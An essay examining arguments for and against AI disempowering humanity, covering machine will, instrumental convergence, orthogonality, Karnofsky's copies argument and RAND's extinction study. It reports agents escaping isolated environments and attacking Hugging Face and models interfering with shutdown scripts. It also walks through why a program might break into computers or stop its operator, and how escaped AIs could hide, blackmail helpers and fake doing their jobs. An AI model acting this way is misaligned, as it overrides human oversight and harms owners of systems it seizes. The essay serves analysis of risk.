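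The author considers two explanations for the large dimension. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs how well a model does at tasks that seem unrelated, so a developer who improves that ability improves the model at all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and models improve at many things only because developers work on each of them. The author takes the weaknesses of the Claude models as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic had concentrated on coding and skill in advanced mathematics didn't follow automatically.

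Each explanation partly supports the critics. In a deep world, they would be right that the dangerous abilities don't come alone, but a company that wanted only a better programming assistant would also get a better hacker. In a contingent world, a company could build the hacker without the other abilities, which supports the narrow version, but progress in hacking wouldn't improve persuasion unless developers paid for that too. Because customers want models that do many things, we should expect broad systems in both worlds.

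The correlation between the abilities may also be weakening. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) applied similar methods to four tests. One dimension accounted for 92% of the variation among models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among models released from September 2024, when developers began to specialise in reasoning. The later group has four models, too few to confirm the change statistically.

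These studies compare models with each other, not with people. Older schoolchildren tend to be better than younger ones at both drawing and arithmetic, so the two skills are correlated, but that doesn't mean any of the children could do an adult's job. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a follow-up to the work of Morris's group, also criticizes existing tests for not covering the full breadth of human cognition and for lacking robust comparisons with human performance. The correlations therefore support the claim that dangerous abilities come in broad systems, but they don't show that those systems have all the abilities of a person.

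### How uneven the abilities are

By July 2026, OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing open problem in mathematics, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). But the same model scored very low on a set of simple games that ordinary people can complete.

The games come from ARC-AGI-3, a test by the ARC Prize Foundation. Each puts the player in an unfamiliar environment without instructions, so the player has to explore, work out the goal, learn how the environment behaves and plan a way to win. Humans can solve all the environments.

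GPT-6 Astra did much better, but how much better depends on the harness, the software that connects a model to its task and determines what it can keep from one step to the next. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness, which let Astra keep only the notes it chose to write. Astra scored 99.9% with a harness that used features designed by OpenAI, which also preserved its hidden reasoning between requests and condensed long conversations. It scored 96.7% with these features even at the lowest reasoning setting. People would probably do worse at a puzzle too if they kept forgetting their thoughts and had only their notes.

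Only the standard harness allows a fair comparison between companies' models. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compared Astra's 99.9%, which came from a different harness, with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% on the standard one. Astra scored 62.7% on the standard harness, which is still a very large improvement.

The higher score is more relevant for judging danger, however, because an attacker would use whatever harness worked best. Sceptics also have reason to be cautious about low scores. Much of the problem on ARC-AGI-3 was memory, which better software could largely fix, but before anyone changed the harness, a low score could easily have looked like an inability to deal with new situations.

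According to TNW, Astra did better than its predecessor on long professional tasks in tests by the firm Artificial Analysis, but worse on customer support in banking, scientific programming in Python and reasoning over long texts. A human mathematician who became much better at research would probably not become worse at answering a bank customer's questions.

Some definitions of AGI would exclude such a system. In 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues proposed one based on a psychological theory that divides human intelligence into several broad abilities. According to Krakauer, they define an AGI as a system that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. A machine with a serious gap in one ability would presumably not qualify, even if it excelled at proving theorems.

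But a gap in a system's abilities doesn't necessarily make it safer. Morris and colleagues warn that the order in which a system acquires abilities may matter for safety, for example if it becomes very good at chemical engineering before it becomes good at ethical reasoning. Its weak ethical reasoning might mean it isn't an AGI by Hendrycks's definition, but would also make it more worrying.

A model's reliability also varies across the tasks it can do. METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task it completes 50% of the time, where length is the time a skilled person would need. Like AISI, METR also uses a stricter 80% horizon, which is shorter because models fail more often at long tasks.

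The difference between 80% and 50% reliability matters for long plans. Suppose a plan has ten stages, the model has an 80% chance of succeeding at each, and any failure ruins the plan. The chance of completing it is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. With a 50% chance at each stage, it falls to about one in a thousand. A model that does impressive things half the time may therefore be unlikely to complete a long plan to take power.

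This calculation is too pessimistic when a model can notice its mistakes and try again. Nearly all of Astra's attacks on Zero Energy succeeded, although each must have included many failed attempts. Nobody was watching that network, so the failures only delayed Astra. In a real attempt to take power, a single failure could alert people able to stop it, and the calculation would then be more accurate.

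### Are language models narrow?

ChatGPT is in the general column of Morris's grid, but at the lowest level. Landgrebe and Smith call it narrow AI because they think it can't go beyond its training material. They compare it to machine translation, which they also consider narrow even though it too covers many languages and subjects.

The disagreement is partly about the word "general". Morris's group calls a system general if it can do many kinds of tasks, including learning new ones. Landgrebe and Smith call it general only if it can go beyond everything that prepared it. Either usage is acceptable, but the choice affects what we can infer from calling a system narrow. We can usually assume that a chess program is harmless because it only plays chess. We can't assume the same of every narrow system if "narrow" also covers a model that can break into company networks, change people's minds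 and prove theorems.

This usage also means that Landgrebe and Smith can't dismiss the broad version by calling any machine with so many abilities an AGI. They can argue only that there is a limit to how well such a machine deals with new situations.

ARC-AGI-3 tests this because ARC Prize built its environments to be unfamiliar and gave no instructions. Astra's scores come from a semi-private set of environments, not the public games. ARC Prize compared the number of actions Astra took to complete each level with the median for people who completed it, from a group of about 500 members of the public. With OpenAI's harness, Astra needed fewer actions than the human median on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. These results contradicted ARC Prize's expectation, before it released the test, that even an AI that solved the games would need substantially more exploration than people.

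The number of actions matters because Landgrebe and Smith, following Scheler, say that an intelligent response must come without trial and error. Astra did explore these games, but people had to as well, so by this standard their responses wouldn't be intelligent either. Landgrebe and Smith could still deny that Astra is intelligent, as they do with AlphaGo, because Astra's training involved trial and error and may have included similar games. But Astra learned unfamiliar games in fewer attempts than most people needed.

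ARC-AGI-3 is therefore strong evidence that language models can handle some situations that aren't much like those in their training. They may still rely on methods they learned in training, but, as with hacking, that limit offers little protection.

Landgrebe and Smith have a better reply, which is that the games are too simple to test their main argument. An ARC-AGI-3 environment is a logic system, because the same action in the same state always has the same result. ARC Prize acknowledges that its test is tightly bounded and doesn't represent the complexity and open-endedness of the real world. It says Astra made meaningful progress towards generalization but doesn't claim that Astra is an AGI.

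So the critics can still say that machines will fail at new situations created by other people. Some evidence fits this view, such as Gemini's failure to foresee GPT-5.2's sudden escalation in Payne's simulated nuclear crisis. People trying to stop a dangerous machine would create such situations. They could change the rules as soon as they saw that the machine had learned them, which ARC Prize's games cannot do.

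## Does taking power require a will?

Landgrebe and Smith can answer the capability reply with the objection they made to Simon. They argue that nothing can seek power without a will, and that chimpanzees have one but computers never can. If they are right, a machine would not seize power even if it were far better than us at everything, including hacking, persuasion and science.

### Why an algorithm cannot want anything

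Landgrebe and Smith give several reasons for denying that machines have a will. According to the summary of Thomson's interview with them, *Where this is no will there is no way* (2023), one reason is that AI always consists of algorithms, which are applied mathematics, and mathematics can't want or intend anything. In their view, the will behind ChatGPT belongs to the people who built it and the people who use it.

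They also hold that machines have no consciousness and therefore no intentional states, which are states about something, such as a belief that it is raining or a wish that it would stop. In their view, a computer has only logical states, and its program determines how one leads to the next.

They also argue, according to the University at Buffalo release, that every AI application rests on human intentions, including intentions to produce random outputs. An engineer who builds a program to surprise her hasn't given it a will, because she intended the surprise. *The Hat Cupboard*, a review of their book, concludes that a machine can never start a fight, take up a hobby or come up with a plan to enslave humanity.

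The mathematical reason is weaker than it looks. An algorithm on paper can't want anything, but a computer running it may still be able to, just as the computer can empty a bank account when the algorithm on paper can't. Landgrebe and Smith are materialists, so they accept that some physical systems, such as people and chimpanzees, have wills. They still have to explain why a computer couldn't have one, and their explanation presumably relies on their argument about complex systems.

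A machine that exists because of human intentions can still do something nobody intended, so the point about human intentions doesn't make machines safe. In the same way, someone who plants bamboo for privacy may crack the neighbour's patio without meaning to. Landgrebe and Smith themselves say, in answer to other commentators, that machines do not always behave as their engineers intend.

### Searle: no consciousness, no motive

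The American philosopher John Searle made a similar argument in 2014. He was already famous for imagining a man in a closed room who knows no Chinese but gives sensible answers to questions in Chinese by following rules for matching symbols. Searle concluded that a computer, which also handles symbols by rules, understands nothing. In "What Your Computer Can't Know", a review of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in the New York Review of Books, he applied this conclusion to the fear of a machine takeover.

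Searle argues that if we fear a malicious superintelligence, its malice has to be real, and that no motive is real without consciousness. He says computers have "no intelligence, no motivation, no autonomy, and no agency", and that we only design them to behave as if they had a psychology. His argument appears in *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015), a response from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies risks from advanced AI.

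Searle thinks computers can be dangerous. He can easily imagine a conscious person programming robots to kill every human they recognise. According to Levine's summary in *John Searle explains why computers will not become our overlords*, Searle thinks computers endanger us only when people misuse them, as people can misuse any tool. Searle also accepts that only behaviour matters when a computer flies an aircraft or wins at chess.

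In *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can't Know"*, Hibbard (2014) replies that behaviour is also what matters for danger. He adds that people competing with each other may use very capable machines carelessly, which requires no malice from the machines. Bostrom had said much the same in the book Searle was reviewing, in two passages that Searle doesn't mention. As MIRI points out, Bostrom took no position on whether a superintelligence would be conscious, and in a note he calls "true intentionality" irrelevant to the book's concerns.

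Searle denies that Deep Blue, the computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, literally played chess, since it wasn't conscious of playing. Perhaps he is right, but his own example shows that a computer can defeat a person at chess without being conscious.

MIRI concedes that a machine might need consciousness to plan or to understand other minds as well as people do, because nobody knows what consciousness does for us. If so, Searle's view would give some protection, since machines without consciousness would be worse than people at both. But we would then expect tests to show this weakness. GPT-6 Astra's attacks on AISI's simulated company required a lot of planning, so either Astra is conscious or that much planning doesn't require consciousness.

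### Treating a machine as if it wanted something

Daniel Dennett, another American philosopher, gave more weight than Searle to behaving "as if". In *The Intentional Stance* (1987) he describes a way of predicting what something will do. You treat it as a rational agent, work out what it should believe and want in its situation, then expect it to do whatever serves those wants. Someone playing a chess computer, for example, can't follow the currents in its circuits and probably hasn't read its program, but can predict that it will move its queen out of danger.

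Dennett holds that anything whose behaviour we can predict reliably and in detail by treating it as having beliefs and desires really does have them. Searle would say that this standard is much too easy to meet, and that a chess computer's desires exist only in the mind of the person predicting its moves.

The capability reply doesn't depend on Dennett being right. Carlsmith asks only whether people can predict a machine's behaviour by treating it as a planner. Even if Searle is right that the chess computer has no wish to save its queen, the prediction that it will do so is just as accurate.

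The stance is easy to overuse, because almost any behaviour can be explained afterwards by some desire. If a program stops halfway through a job, someone can always say that it wanted a rest. The stance is useful only if it helps us predict behaviour, so anyone who predicts that machines will seek power needs a reason to expect it.

### When a task is reason enough

Stephen Omohundro in 2008 and Bostrom in 2012 offered such a reason, instrumental convergence, which Carlsmith's argument also uses. It relies on a distinction between final goals, which an agent pursues for their own sake, and instrumental goals, which it pursues because they help with something else. The convergent instrumental goals include self-improvement, acquiring resources and staying in operation.

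Suppose a company gives a program 5,000 scheduling problems, one computer and 24 hours, and scores it by how many problems it solves. The computer solves 10 an hour, so a program that uses only that computer will solve 240. If the program instead spends the first two hours breaking into nine more computers of the same speed, the ten computers can work for the remaining 22 hours and solve 2,200. If the break-in fails, the company switches the program off before it has solved any.

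If *p* is the chance that the break-in succeeds, the expected score from trying it is 2,200*p*. This is more than 240 whenever *p* is above about 11%, so by this score the break-in would be the better plan even if it failed four times out of five.

Avoiding shutdown can be valuable for the same reason. Suppose the operator plans to switch off a program with one computer after 12 hours, so that it solves 120 problems instead of 240. Stopping her would let it solve 120 more, and the program can calculate this without fearing death or wanting to rule anyone.

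The psychologist Steven Pinker objects that being smart is different from wanting something, and that the urge to dominate comes from our evolutionary history. MIRI agrees that intelligence doesn't come with any particular final goal. But the scheduling program has no urge to dominate, and Stuart Russell, an AI researcher whom MIRI quotes, still expects a sufficiently capable system to preserve itself and acquire resources "not for their own sake, but to succeed in its assigned task".

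The example makes the generous assumptions that the program has information about the other computers, can break into them and includes break-ins among the options it evaluates. It also assumes that the score leaves out the harm. If the company deducted 1,000 points for each computer entered without permission, a successful break-in would score 2,200 − 9,000, or −6,800, and the program would score higher by using only its own computer.

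An agent also won't necessarily go after resources just because they would help it. Many employees could do their jobs better with a competitor's confidential files, and most never try to steal them. Developers might train machines to be equally restrained. But Russell worries that developers will leave something important out of the objective, and that a system which optimises hard will often push whatever they left out to an extreme.

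### What is left of the safety claim?

A critic can consistently accept that a machine might behave like the scheduling program and deny that it has a will. The denial may matter for blame. Landgrebe and Smith say that people are as responsible for a machine's output as they were for building Cologne Cathedral, and someone who agrees will blame the company for the break-in. But the owners of the nine computers have lost control of them whether or not the program has a will.

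A critic who infers safety from the absence of a will must also assume that nothing without a will can behave like a power-seeker. That assumption requires "will" to mean more than inner experience. People with a will choose their own aims, return to them after interruptions and start things nobody asked them to start. A machine that couldn't do this would stop when its task ended, and keeping power over people is a task that never ends. The agents that broke into Hugging Face fit this description fairly well, since they could act only during runs that OpenAI had started.

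This version of the argument would give real protection, but it now depends on what machines can do, and people could supply much of what machines lack. An instruction to keep a company profitable has no natural end. An operator can schedule a program to start again every morning, and the program can leave notes for its next run. The agent that attacked a European telecommunications company kept going for more than two weeks, although a person had presumably chosen the target.

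A human will might also be enough by itself, because a small group in control of very capable machines could disempower everybody else. *The Hat Cupboard* identifies our use of AI as the real danger. If such a group succeeded, the title of Landgrebe and Smith's book would still be true, because machines would not rule the world, but people would have had good reason to fear AI despite the book's subtitle, *Artificial Intelligence without Fear*.

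### Did the machines only do as they were told?

Some recent findings look like instrumental convergence. In experiments in 2025, language models working through a list of problems sometimes interfered with a script that was about to shut them down. The break-in at Hugging Face and the similar incidents at other organisations seem to fit the same pattern. In each case, nobody had asked for the behaviour, and it could have helped with the task.

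A rival interpretation is that the models only did what people had told them to do. Developers train models to finish tasks, and the agents at OpenAI had instructions to hack. A model told to solve a list of problems may reasonably put solving them ahead of a shutdown notice. On this view, the models were obedient but took their instructions too literally and had a poor sense of limits.

This reading is plausible, and it fits Landgrebe and Smith's view because the only will involved is human. But it is also compatible with instrumental convergence, which likewise starts from an assigned task. Under both explanations, a machine will sometimes take more access than anyone intended.

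A third possibility is that a model has acquired aims of its own. If models only overdo their tasks, clearer instructions should mostly solve the problem, and the behaviour should stop when the task ends. If they have other aims, the behaviour may return in new situations whatever their instructions. The Hugging Face agents are hard to classify. Most of what they did served the test, but some agents put the group's experiments ahead of their own tasks, which is odd for a system only carrying out its orders. They may have treated the group's success as part of the job.

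None of these agents is known to have tried to gain lasting power over people. The findings show that a machine doesn't need a human-like will to take things it wasn't offered, but doing so is still very far from ruling anyone.

### Müller and Cannon's dilemma

The scheduling program never asks whether scheduling is worth so much trouble. Perhaps a more intelligent machine would. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, so that a brilliant machine might care only about making paperclips. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, examine how this thesis supports the standard argument for existential risk, which they reconstruct as follows:

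1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. So superintelligent AI poses an existential risk for humanity.

Müller and Cannon think both premises are true, but only if "intelligence" changes its meaning between them. In premise (1) it means general intelligence, and people would lose control because the machine greatly exceeded them at nearly everything. In premise (2) it means instrumental intelligence, the ability to find good means to a given end. This change of meaning makes the argument invalid, so they try each meaning in both premises.

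If both premises are about general intelligence, (2) becomes doubtful. People can reflect on their goals and change them, sometimes for ethical reasons. Someone brought up to count grains of sand could come to see this as a waste of a life. A machine that was much better than us at thinking should be able to do the same, so we can't assume it would keep a monstrous goal.

If both premises are about instrumental intelligence, premise (1) becomes doubtful. AlphaGo is very good at finding ways to win, but it has no information about anything outside the board. Omohundro imagines a chess computer that realises it would win more games with more electricity, or with no humans to interfere. Müller and Cannon answer that it would have to step outside the "frame" of chess to realise this. They contrast a foot soldier, who works out how to carry out an order, with a general, who has to keep deciding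 which problem matters and may give up a battle to win the war. A machine that could change frames like the general would be well on the way to general intelligence.

They consider it arbitrary to assume that the AI would stop there. In their example, a much improved AlphaGo can supposedly work out that it can't win if someone turns it off, but not that some things are more important than winning at Go.

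### Can a machine think about ethics and ignore it?

Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. A superintelligent machine could certainly think about ethics, but it might not act on what it thought. If its goal were to make paperclips, it would judge a switch to protecting ecosystems by how many paperclips would result, and switching would usually mean fewer. Häggström concludes that the machine would protect its goal from change, so keeping the goal is another convergent instrumental goal.

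He allows for exceptions. A stronger AI might threaten to destroy every paperclip unless the machine adopted ecosystem protection as its goal, and promise a permanent heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips if it did. The machine would then change its goal because doing so would lead to more paperclips. Because of such cases, Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) distinguish two versions of the orthogonality thesis in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*. The exceptions refute the strong version, on which nearly any combination of intelligence and goal is possible in any environment, but not the weak version, on which nearly any combination is possible in some environment.

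Häggström admits that his main answer is partly circular, because it assumes that a machine can have a stable final goal of this kind. The answer would fail if there were objective moral truths, any sufficiently intelligent agent could discover them, and knowing them compelled the agent to act on them. Philosophers dispute all three conditions. Even if all three held, people might not be safe. If only pleasure mattered morally, a perfectly moral machine might replace people with something that felt more of it.

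In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, Dung (2024) also rejects the idea that a superintelligence must have good goals. He argues that people who infer this from moral realism misunderstand what follows from the claim that moral beliefs motivate action. He also argues that current AI research gives further reasons to expect bad goals.

A simpler answer is that the ability to reflect on goals doesn't guarantee good ones in people. In *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid?*, an online discussion that one of the two philosophers opened, a participant points out that Hitler and Andrew Wiles, who proved Fermat's Last Theorem, both had general intelligence and pursued very different goals for years. Müller and Cannon could reply that a superintelligence would reflect better than any person has, but they would then need a reason to think that better reflection leads to kinder goals.

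*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) uses biology to argue against the orthogonality thesis. It argues that evolved intelligence has values built in, because what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish, and it calls the paperclip scenario highly unrealistic. This is a fair reason to doubt that a very intelligent machine would have a goal as silly as making paperclips. It is less reassuring about safety, because values that help an organism flourish may be bad for its neighbours, as a fox's are for hens.

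### A reply that never claims general intelligence

The capability reply avoids the change of meaning that Müller and Cannon object to. It doesn't depend on the claim that a dangerous machine would exceed us at nearly everything, so "intelligence" can keep its instrumental sense throughout. The reply is compatible with Müller and Cannon's conclusion that the main issue we face is highly capable instrumental AI, which could cause significant damage if people design or use it badly, and is perhaps a catastrophic risk.

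Their question about frames still applies, though. A machine that takes power has to recognize that electricity, money and the people who might switch it off are relevant to its task. AlphaGo can't do this, so the question is a strong objection to any version of the reply that relies on such a narrow machine. Language models differ because their training material covers all these subjects. The Hugging Face agents changed frames when they turned from their assigned task to the test's scorer, even though Landgrebe and Smith would call them narrow.

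Most of the same agents took part in the attack, but some refused on ethical grounds, so Müller and Cannon seem to be right that a machine able to widen its frame can also have ethical thoughts. Perhaps more capable agents would refuse more often, but the incident gives no reason to count on it.

The impossibility critics can't easily use Müller and Cannon's argument. The argument is reassuring only if a machine can judge its own goal to be wrong and give it up for that reason, which takes general intelligence and something very like a will. Landgrebe and Smith say that no machine can have either. If they are right, a machine given a harmful task could not recognize that the task was wrong and stop for that reason.

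## Would mastery of a few domains be enough against a whole society?

A machine that can hack, persuade, plan and do research better than any human expert, and that behaves as if it wanted power, could still fail. It would face governments, armies, companies and billions of people, most of whom would want to stay in charge. The impossibility critics can also object that wars, markets and politics are complex systems, with the seven properties that Landgrebe and Smith say put them beyond mathematical modelling. If no machine can model a society, presumably no machine can steer one.

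### Do people cope?

Simon has an answer to this, although he developed it for a different question, whether the brain is a computer. He takes Landgrebe and Smith to argue roughly as follows:

1. Computers cannot model some complex systems accurately enough for people to rely on the results.
2. People cope with such systems.
3. If brains were computers, people could cope with these systems only by modelling them that accurately.
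4. So brains are not computers.

Simon accepts (1) for the sake of argument and asks what "cope" means. It might mean doing as well as we would if we had accurate models of the systems around us. In this sense (2) is false, because anyone with such models would have astonishing control over nature, which we don't have. A traveller who can't find out next month's weather packs both suntan lotion and an umbrella. People alienate friends by accident, elect con men and lose their savings on the stock market. Simon thinks that most winners of presidential elections are muddling along too, though they may look like brilliant strategists.

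If "cope" only means muddling along, (2) is true but (3) is doubtful. People muddle along with rules of thumb and rough statistics, and a computer can use those without an accurate model of the whole system.

Human rulers steer societies without a model of them, so a critic who says that machines can't steer a society because they can't model one faces the same dilemma.

Simon mentions that people also cope by making their surroundings simpler. Traffic lights save a driver at a busy junction from having to predict what a dozen strangers will do. Rulers can do something similar to a population with a curfew, which makes it much easier to tell who is planning something at night. So a machine that already had some power might face a less complex society than the one it started with, though it would first have to gain that power.

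Landgrebe and Smith reply that this was never their argument. They agree that it has a flaw and invite Simon, as its author, to fix it. They also say (1) is false, which must be a slip, because (1) is the main thesis of their book. They object to the idea that people cope with an environmental niche, as other animals do. They say humans have no niche because human intelligence is universal. People can apply it to any subject, anywhere, and to the past, present or future, and in their view only a complex system could have such an ability.

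They can fairly disown the argument, since their own case is about what engineers can build. But universality concerns how many subjects people can think about, not how well they think about them, so a general can consider every aspect of a war and still lose it.

Universality might also let people move a conflict into areas that suit them. A town that loses its computers can go back to paper, and dockworkers can refuse to unload a ship. People could repeatedly exploit any serious gap in a machine's abilities, as the attackers of the Go program KataGo did, though with a machine that has broad abilities they would first have to find a gap that mattered.

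### Playing better than the opponent

A player wins a contest by doing better than the opponent, which can require much less than predicting everything that will happen. A casino can't calculate where a roulette ball will stop, but it makes money from the game every year because the odds are slightly in its favour. A player with a 55% chance of winning each of 101 independent contests has about an 84% chance of winning most of them.

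Landgrebe and Smith could fairly answer that a casino knows its odds because the roulette wheel never changes, while the odds in politics do. They could also point to the gamble they borrow from Peters, in which the players' average wealth grows even though most of them are ruined. An advantage on average is enough only for someone who can survive occasional losses. A machine that would be switched off after a single defeat has to win every time, so a small advantage would not be enough.

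How much harm a defeat does therefore matters as much as how skilled the AI is. People have an advantage here, since a society can lose many battles and recover. But disempowerment is permanent by definition, so people would have to avoid it every time.

### Several hundred million copies

In his Cold Takes blog post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), Karnofsky argues that AI could defeat the combined forces of the entire world if it tried. By "defeat" he means that the machines could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everybody. He assumes that many AIs work together to overthrow humanity, and leaves aside why they would want to. He thinks skills like Bostrom's superpowers would be enough, but he is more interested in AIs that are only about as capable as people, which he argues could win by outnumbering us.

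He bases his estimate of their numbers on the fact that training a model takes far more computation than running it. He assumes that training the first human-level system takes 10³⁰ arithmetic operations and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ operations per second. Dividing the first number by the second gives 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years, so the computers that trained the system could run several hundred million copies of it for about a year each. That is over 100 times the number of people in the American armed forces, including reserves, and 5% to 10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money and rent more computers to run more copies.

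These inputs are rough. The central estimate in the report Karnofsky relies on is that running a copy would take ten times as much computation, which would reduce the number of copies to about 30 million. That is still more than ten times the number of people in the American armed forces. Karnofsky also says the number of copies would be higher if he used all of the report's central assumptions, because training would take more computation too.

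Karnofsky thinks a large population of AIs would find somewhere safe to run even if people tried to unplug their servers, though he agrees that this would make things harder for them. They might persuade, pay or blackmail people into renting property and servers for them. They might also break the security of the company that runs them and make it look as if they were still doing their jobs. If people had already put AIs in charge of drones and other weapons, the AIs could defend a piece of territory. He compares them to rebels who avoid small, hopeless attacks and wait until they can all act together.

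He also considers a world in which people run only a few human-level AIs. He thinks this may be more dangerous in some ways, because there would be plenty of spare computers and little competition for them. A single AI that escaped could copy itself onto a few servers, find some human helpers and grow from there.

Karnofsky's argument is hard to use against critics who say AGI is impossible, because it starts with a system that can do almost anything a person working remotely can do. By almost anyone's definition, that is an AGI. Someone who grants that AGI is impossible can still assume that an AI could be copied many times, but not that each copy would have such a wide range of skills. Millions of copies of an AI that is very good at hacking could attack a great many networks at once, but they would have no abilities that a single copy lacks, and they would all share the same weaknesses,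 just as every copy of KataGo falls for the same trick.

He also assumes that the AIs cooperate, which OpenAI's agents did only imperfectly when they attacked Hugging Face.

### How much superiority is sufficient?

Dung argued in 2024 that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100. He thinks AI short of superintelligence might be enough if it surpasses people in some of the domains that bring power, such as hacking or military strategy. This is close to what Carlsmith calls "advanced capabilities".

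His argument has five premises, all about what happens by 2100. People will be able to build an AI capable of disempowering humanity. If they can build one, they will. If they do, at least one such AI will have goals that its designers didn't want. If so, at least one of those AIs will try to disempower humanity. If it tries, it will succeed.

The last premise is true almost by definition, because Dung calls an AI "capable" of disempowering humanity only if it would succeed when it tried. An AI that hacked brilliantly but lost to a determined government would not be capable in this sense. Everything people might do to resist must therefore be accounted for in the first premise, where it is easy to overlook.

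He supports the first premise by comparing AI with us. He says that humans came to dominate other mammals because of superior cognitive abilities, and that AI has further advantages. It processes signals faster, never gets tired, can coordinate almost instantly and can copy itself. It might also improve AI research, and people may voluntarily connect it to infrastructure and weapons. He concludes that a being sufficiently superior to us in enough important domains could normally disempower us.

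That is hard to deny, but only because of the word "sufficiently". The capability reply depends on whether three or four domains are sufficient, and the comparison with other mammals can't settle that any more than the comparison with chimpanzees did. Dung's argument that people can build such a machine is also mostly an argument that they can build AGI. He argues that scaling up the methods behind current language models may well lead to AGI, which an impossibility critic would reject. AI that excels in only a few domains should be easier to build, but it is also more doubtful that it could defeat a whole society.

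### Capability and power

Another objection is that a system can have an ability without being in a position to use it. *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) rejects treating AI as a separate species and compares it to electricity and the internet, which changed the world a great deal without becoming rivals to anyone. It also divides "intelligence" into capability and power. For example, the most capable surgeon in a country has no power to operate unless a hospital lets her.

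*Existential and/or Normal Technology* (dkalish) describes a diagram that contrasts two views of how growing capability might lead to loss of control. People who worry about superintelligence tend to assume that a more capable machine will be more powerful, so they concentrate on keeping control of very powerful machines. Narayanan and Kapoor do not assume that greater capability brings greater power, and they look for safety in institutions, incentives and regulation. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes their prediction that people and organisations will mostly stay in control, and that people's jobs will increasingly involve working with AI and controlling it.

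According to a summary, *AI as Normal Technology* proposes methods that include audits, monitoring, fail-safes and "least privilege", which means giving a program access only to what its task requires. An AI that schedules hospital appointments would then be unable to access the payroll, however clever it was. The summary also says that the paper attributes human power to tools and not to raw intelligence, which is close to Carlsmith's doubt about the comparison with chimpanzees.

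Narayanan and Kapoor are right that capability and power are different, but some abilities lead to power more directly than others. Even superb mathematical skill gives a machine no new access to anything, while hacking and persuasion are ways of getting access that nobody meant to give. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's agents hacked their way out of their isolated environments but gained no power over whether OpenAI kept running them.

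People might keep plenty of power even if AI systems gained a lot of it. Bales (2024), in *AI takeover and human disempowerment*, mostly assumes that AI systems will acquire substantial power and asks what else must be true for this to disempower people. He counts money as power because it helps with many different goals. An AI that became extremely rich by trading shares would be powerful, but people could still run the central bank, the courts and the army, and could tax or confiscate its earnings. Karnofsky's several hundred million copies would be an enormous workforce, but that might not be enough to disempower people either, since China has a larger workforce and does not rule the world.

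### Electricity, chips and repairs

An AI at war with humanity would also be fighting the people who keep its hardware running. People run the power stations and mend the lines that supply its data centres. Its chips fail and need replacing, and new ones come from factories that rely on skilled workers and on suppliers in many countries.

RAND ran into this problem when it studied whether AI could cause human extinction, in a report published in May 2025. Michael Vermeer, who led the work, writes in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that his team started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. They ignored whether AI would try to cause extinction and asked only whether it could succeed by exploiting nuclear weapons, disease or climate change.

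Nuclear weapons would probably not be enough. Even if an AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads, some people would survive the explosions, the fallout and the nuclear winter. Disease is a more plausible threat. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could eventually revive the species, but the team thought that a combination of pathogens could probably come close to killing everyone. The AI would still have to reach the communities that isolated themselves. Ordinary global warming would leave people somewhere to live, if only near the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide, and a few hundred million tonnes of them could make the whole planet uninhabitable. The hypothesis that AI could not cause human extinction therefore held for nuclear weapons but looks doubtful for pathogens and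 industrial gases.

In every case the AI would need four things:

- the objective of causing extinction;
- control of the physical systems involved, such as missile launchers or chemical plants;
- the ability to persuade people to help it and to hide what it was doing;
- the ability to carry on without people once society had started to collapse.

The team concluded that the attempt would fail without all four. According to The Sociable, the study's overall finding was that AI is currently unlikely to wipe out humanity on its own, though it could cause considerable devastation if people gave it that aim and enough access. Vermeer thinks it is plausible that somebody could create an AI with all four, perhaps without meaning to.

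Extinction is much harder to cause than disempowerment. If a nuclear war left scattered groups of survivors near the poles, the species would have escaped extinction, but those people would have little say over humanity's future. RAND's argument that people are too numerous and too widely spread to wipe out offers little reassurance about disempowerment, because governments, banks and power grids are far more concentrated than people are.

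A commenter on *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, a LessWrong reply to the study, suggests that the order of events also matters, and expects loss of control to come before extinction. A machine that already ruled people could make some of them build weapons and use them on the rest, and it could take as long as it needed. This is a reasonable criticism of treating extinction as one large operation, but the difficulty then becomes explaining how the machine came to rule.

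How much physical dependence on people constrains a machine depends on its goal. A machine seeking to kill everybody would first have to replace the work they do. One seeking only control could leave people in the power stations, as kings left peasants in the fields. The workers could then bargain by threatening to stop work. But their own hospitals and water pumps would need the same electricity, so a long strike might harm them before it harmed the machine.

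Robots could eventually remove this protection. In a separate publication on robotics, RAND warns that millions of robots may one day be "a software update away" from serving a hostile AI. It also says the benefits of robots will probably outweigh the risks in most contexts, and that existing safety practices could reduce the danger if people applied them properly. To do without people, an AI would need machines that could repair power lines, run factories and build more machines like themselves. Robots that carry boxes would not help it make chips, even if it seized a million of them.

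### One chain or several routes?

Every account of a machine takeover has several steps. In a typical sequence, an AI does something with serious effects, the effects spread, people fail to stop them, a catastrophe follows, and people fail to recover. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) insists that each step needs its own argument, since it is easy to mistake evidence for one step for evidence for all. By this standard, GPT-6 Astra's success against AISI's simulated company provides evidence about an early step but almost none about whether people would recover.

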